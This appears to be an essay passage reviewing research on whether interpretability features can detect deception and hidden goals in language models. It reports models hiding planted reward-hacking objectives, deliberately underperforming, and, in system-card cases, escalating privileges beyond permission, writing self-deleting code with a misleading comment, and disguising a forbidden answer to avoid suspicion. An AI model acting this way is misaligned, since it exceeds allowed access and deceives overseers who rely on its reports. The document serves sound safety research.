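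*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of lies, told by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Detectors trained on all the features at one layer did about as well as, or slightly worse than, detectors trained on the raw activations. So the features together seem to keep most of the information about lying, even if an inspector can't find it by searching the labels for "deception".

### Keeping a secret on instruction

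One steering experiment, in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), looks like a success. Lim, Leow and Chia gave the small model Qwen3-4B a random string of characters as a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computation done by part of a layer instead of just rebuilding the layer's activations. This makes it easier to trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later ones.

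The researchers traced these connections from words such as "private" and "confidential" in the prompt to the answer, and collected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the word. When they turned down the ten that appeared most often, the model revealed the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret. Turning down just two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the same effect. Turning down other pairs from the top ten made the model reveal the word 45.8% of the time on average.

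Lim and colleagues count any refusal to reveal the word as deception. But Qwen had been instructed to keep the word confidential, as a bank's chatbot might be with other information, and a refusal doesn't necessarily give the user a false belief. The features may carry that instruction from the prompt to the answer, in which case weakening them makes the model act as if it had never been asked to keep the word secret.

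The steering was also very strong. The formula subtracts five times a feature's own activation, so a feature at strength *x* ends up at

$$x-5x=-4x$$

which the feature could never reach naturally. Turning the ten features up instead should have made the model more secretive, but it made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had been keeping it. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model.

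*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's features when the prompt asks for truthful answers and when it asks for deceptive ones. A few switch almost completely, including one in layer 16 that is active almost only under truthful instructions and one in layer 32 that is strongly active under deceptive ones. These features could be very useful for detecting whether somebody has told a model to lie, but they may not detect a model that lies for its own reasons, because its prompt would contain no such instruction.

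Researchers can avoid this by training the secret into the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests whether an auditor can recover a secret from a model that conceals it, and finds that descriptions of the active features help. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, it did better by writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little to find in its activations. An inspector who asks a model directly about its goals might have the same problem.

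### Finding a goal that researchers planted

During training, a separate program called a reward model scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. For the audit that had encouraged Amodei in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the hidden goal.

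The audit of the model's features had an unusual advantage because its autoencoder had been trained on the made-up documents that taught the model about the flaws (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Researchers could also uncover the flaws without features. When they had the model continue a third-person description of an AI assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the flaws, compared with 1.2% when they had it write the user's next message. Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

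Sheshadri and colleagues made the test harder in their replication. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 such flaws. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, tell people to vote, or write numbers with needless decimal places. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of the flaws. It exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to deny doing any of this, after which automated questioning almost never got it to confess. The two sampling tricks from the original audit also failed.

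They next looked at an ordinary public autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They took the 20 features most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply and found that one of them, feature 30277, fired wherever the model exploited a flaw. It fired on the film recommendations, the appeals to vote, the unnecessary decimals and the documents about reward models, which have almost nothing in common except the hidden goal.

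An auditor might have missed this result. In the original Llama, feature 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. Someone relying on its old label would have had no reason to suspect a hidden goal, and the researchers don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. The feature may also just track the subject of reward models, which the model has learned to associate with these odd habits, and have little to do with wanting a high score.

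An independent note, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, uses the replication's data, which include 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that hides the objective and one that admits it. However, the confessions discuss the flaws and the denials don't, so features could separate them by topic alone.

Single cases like these can't show how often features help. To measure that, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another quietly favours Russia's interests, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

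With chat alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue, which requires no access to its internals. Autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one that had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, by drawing Haiku's attention to features about AI governance and criticism of government. But other tools helped more:

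| What the investigator had | Times it found the bias against AI regulation, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and autoencoder features | 8 |
| Chat and an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Chat and many prepared openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Chat and many prepared texts for the model to continue | 15 |

Haiku sometimes failed to use relevant features. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have used the clue, and the researchers expect this problem to lessen as AI agents improve. However, these models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because short, narrow training tends to leave obvious traces.

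None of these behaviours is much like a model deliberately failing a test so that it will be released. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer case. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could examine the models' internals, question them and retrain them, but could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming.

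### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

OpenAI had reported no deception or power-seeking features in GPT-4. A year later, its researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a set of features in GPT-4o that are closer to motives than anything in the 2024 paper. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers about other things. They produced the same effect by finetuning models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model, finetuned only on incorrect advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

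The researchers graded each model's answers to 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, so they knew which models misbehaved. Using an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they compared each feature's average strength on these questions before and after finetuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Strengthening these features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them made the misbehaving models behave better.

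The most powerful feature fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a part. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Finetuning on bad advice then made it play them more often, because such characters would give bad advice.

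The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this adds little because the 44 questions had already done so. The feature was more useful as an early warning, since it sometimes rose before the questions detected misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the 44 questions even though other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

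It's hard to say what the feature detected at 5%. The model may have been slightly corrupted in a way the questions missed, or it may have been harmless but had a villainous persona that was slightly easier to elicit. Either way, a developer would want to know, because more of the same data does produce bad behaviour.

The result made Wang and colleagues more optimistic about sparse autoencoders, and they say they made faster progress with them than with simpler methods. But they also explain that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could produce it at will, they had a nearly identical healthy model for comparison, and the narrow training probably made the change stand out. They also tried ranking the features using only the finetuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100,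 but somebody would have had to recognise their importance among the other 96.

A persona explains more than a concept does because it accounts for bad behaviour across unrelated subjects, but it still isn't a goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes the model answer like a comically evil character and suggest illegal acts more often, but it doesn't increase factual errors. The results don't show this character choosing its actions to bring about a particular outcome.

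In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dropped the need for a healthy model when choosing features. They took prompts to which a model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and used attribution to ask which features favoured the bad one. At token *t* of the prompt, the attribution of feature *i* to an answer is

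$$\delta_{i,t}=-\left(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right)\left((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right)$$

Here **x**ₜ is the activation, **x̄** is the average activation over many prompts, and **g**ₜ is how much a small change in the activation changes the answer's loss, which is lower when the answer is more likely. Suppose the activation lies 6 units further along a feature's direction than average, and each unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.05 and that of the good answer by 0.01. The feature's attribution is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 for the bad answer and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the good one. Its score is the difference, 0.24.

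The prompt is the same in both cases, so its activations are too. A monitor that measures how strongly features fire on the prompt therefore could not predict which answer the model would give. The method instead examines how the later layers use those features, and it found more features that could steer the behaviour than comparing activations did.

One of the two models in the study gave malicious answers after training on bad health advice. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, which is close to sycophancy. The researchers were surprised that the same feature ranked highest for both. It activates on long, angry political arguments, and its direction makes words such as "outrage" and "screaming" more likely. Strengthening the feature in well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

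The link between a political outrage feature and sycophancy shows that a feature can promote bad behaviour very different from the texts that activate it. Claude's sycophantic praise feature seemed a more obvious place to look for the cause of sycophancy because it fires on flattery. The link doesn't explain why the model validated people, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing say only that the overlap deserves more attention.

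### Features in checks before release

Anthropic now examines features when it tests new models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. Both happened while Anthropic was using them for programming, so nobody had planted a goal in them or told them to lie.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and called the idea "sneaky". It also designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and added a comment with the innocent explanation that this would keep later comparisons of the file clean. But features for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the cleanup commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired on the line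 that set off the exploit. A second tool, which turns activations into sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the other case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model then submitted the answer without saying how it had got it, and widened the margin of error to look less suspicious. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

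The features mostly confirmed what the transcripts already showed. For example, the remark about an implausibly tight range would have made any reader suspect a cover-up. The features are most informative where the transcripts are ambiguous. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic concludes that the search was an accident. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a deliberate search would have activated some feature the researchers would recognise. In the first case, the features count against the innocent explanation in the comment. But a model that has learned how self-deleting code looks to a security expert might represent concealment even when it is tidying up for the stated reason.

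The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions these features alongside Mythos Preview's reckless and deceptive actions, and argues that monitoring and evaluating models has become harder.

The system card also shows that blocking features for risky code did not always make Mythos more aggressive. In one case where the model was hunting for login credentials, turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it use ordinary means instead. Turning the feature up moderately also reduced the hunting, because the model refused more often. In other situations, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action, and refusals became more common than the bad action only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and the sense that it is wrong. Someone inspecting the model might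 therefore need to draw opposite conclusions from weak and strong activation of the same feature.

Anthropic also investigated why some kinds of misbehaviour had increased during training, but features were little help. A feature's effect often changed during training, and researchers found no clear relation between how much its activity had shifted and what it did when they steered with it. In some cases, they learned more by searching the training data for particular phrases and commands. These results are much less clear than those from GPT-4o, perhaps because the full training of a commercial model changes it far more than training on a few thousand examples of bad advice does.

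Features may be more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, an automated system sampled conversations from the training of Mythos Preview and picked out those where features for deception, cheating, distress or awareness of being tested were above the 99th percentile in strength. This lets people read the most suspicious conversations first and doesn't require the features to be right every time.

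The card's most novel findings concern models that know they are being tested, but these came from other tools. The second tool's sentences suggest that the model was aware of a test in 7.6% of its turns in simulated conversations, usually without mentioning it. In one such turn, it refused to help somebody buy enriched uranium. The model treated the danger as real in its visible reasoning, while the tool's sentences described a safety evaluation. In ordinary programming sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. A linear probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the tool's sentences, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

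The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 again uses analyses of the model's internals. Anthropic says they indicate that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out, and that it doesn't always mention when it is aware of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of how often a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. By design, this measure misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

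### Why verified lies are scarce

Each of these tests requires independent knowledge that a model was deceiving people, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such knowledge is rarer than it seems. Many apparent lies are role-play. In one example, a prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini denies the breach, but it also describes snapping to attention and keeping its face a mask of calm, as if writing a thriller. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to send prompts from the same collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

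That doubt applies strongly to *The Secret Agenda*. A person who lies in a party game isn't betraying anyone, and a model might represent the lie as an ordinary move. The deception features didn't activate during plain falsehoods, which could mean either that they missed the deception or that they were correctly inactive because nobody was really being deceived. The test can't settle how good the features are while people disagree about which reading is correct.

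In other cases, a model may be following instructions. In one set of questions, a user says that a correct answer will help them make a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a well-meant lie, but then explained that it was deliberately frustrating the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found its main exception in a similar setting, where features improved some of the detectors. The features may have been responding to the danger in the question as much as to any dishonesty in the answer.

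A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. If Gemini believed this, it was mistaken rather than lying, so a lie detector should not flag its answer as a lie.

Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, since falsehoods are easier to produce. But they still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as false. Researchers can also train a model to deceive. They then know how it behaves, but not why, because a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to react to the name. The replication of Anthropic's audit gives better evidence of why its model behaved as it did, since the model exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

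The clearest evidence of deception usually comes from a model's written reasoning, as it did in the second Mythos cover-up. But if researchers count a case as deception only when the model has written down its intentions, a feature can pass the test just by responding to those words. Researchers would learn little about whether the feature also works when a model doesn't write down its plans, and in those cases they would have no written statement of intent to check it against.
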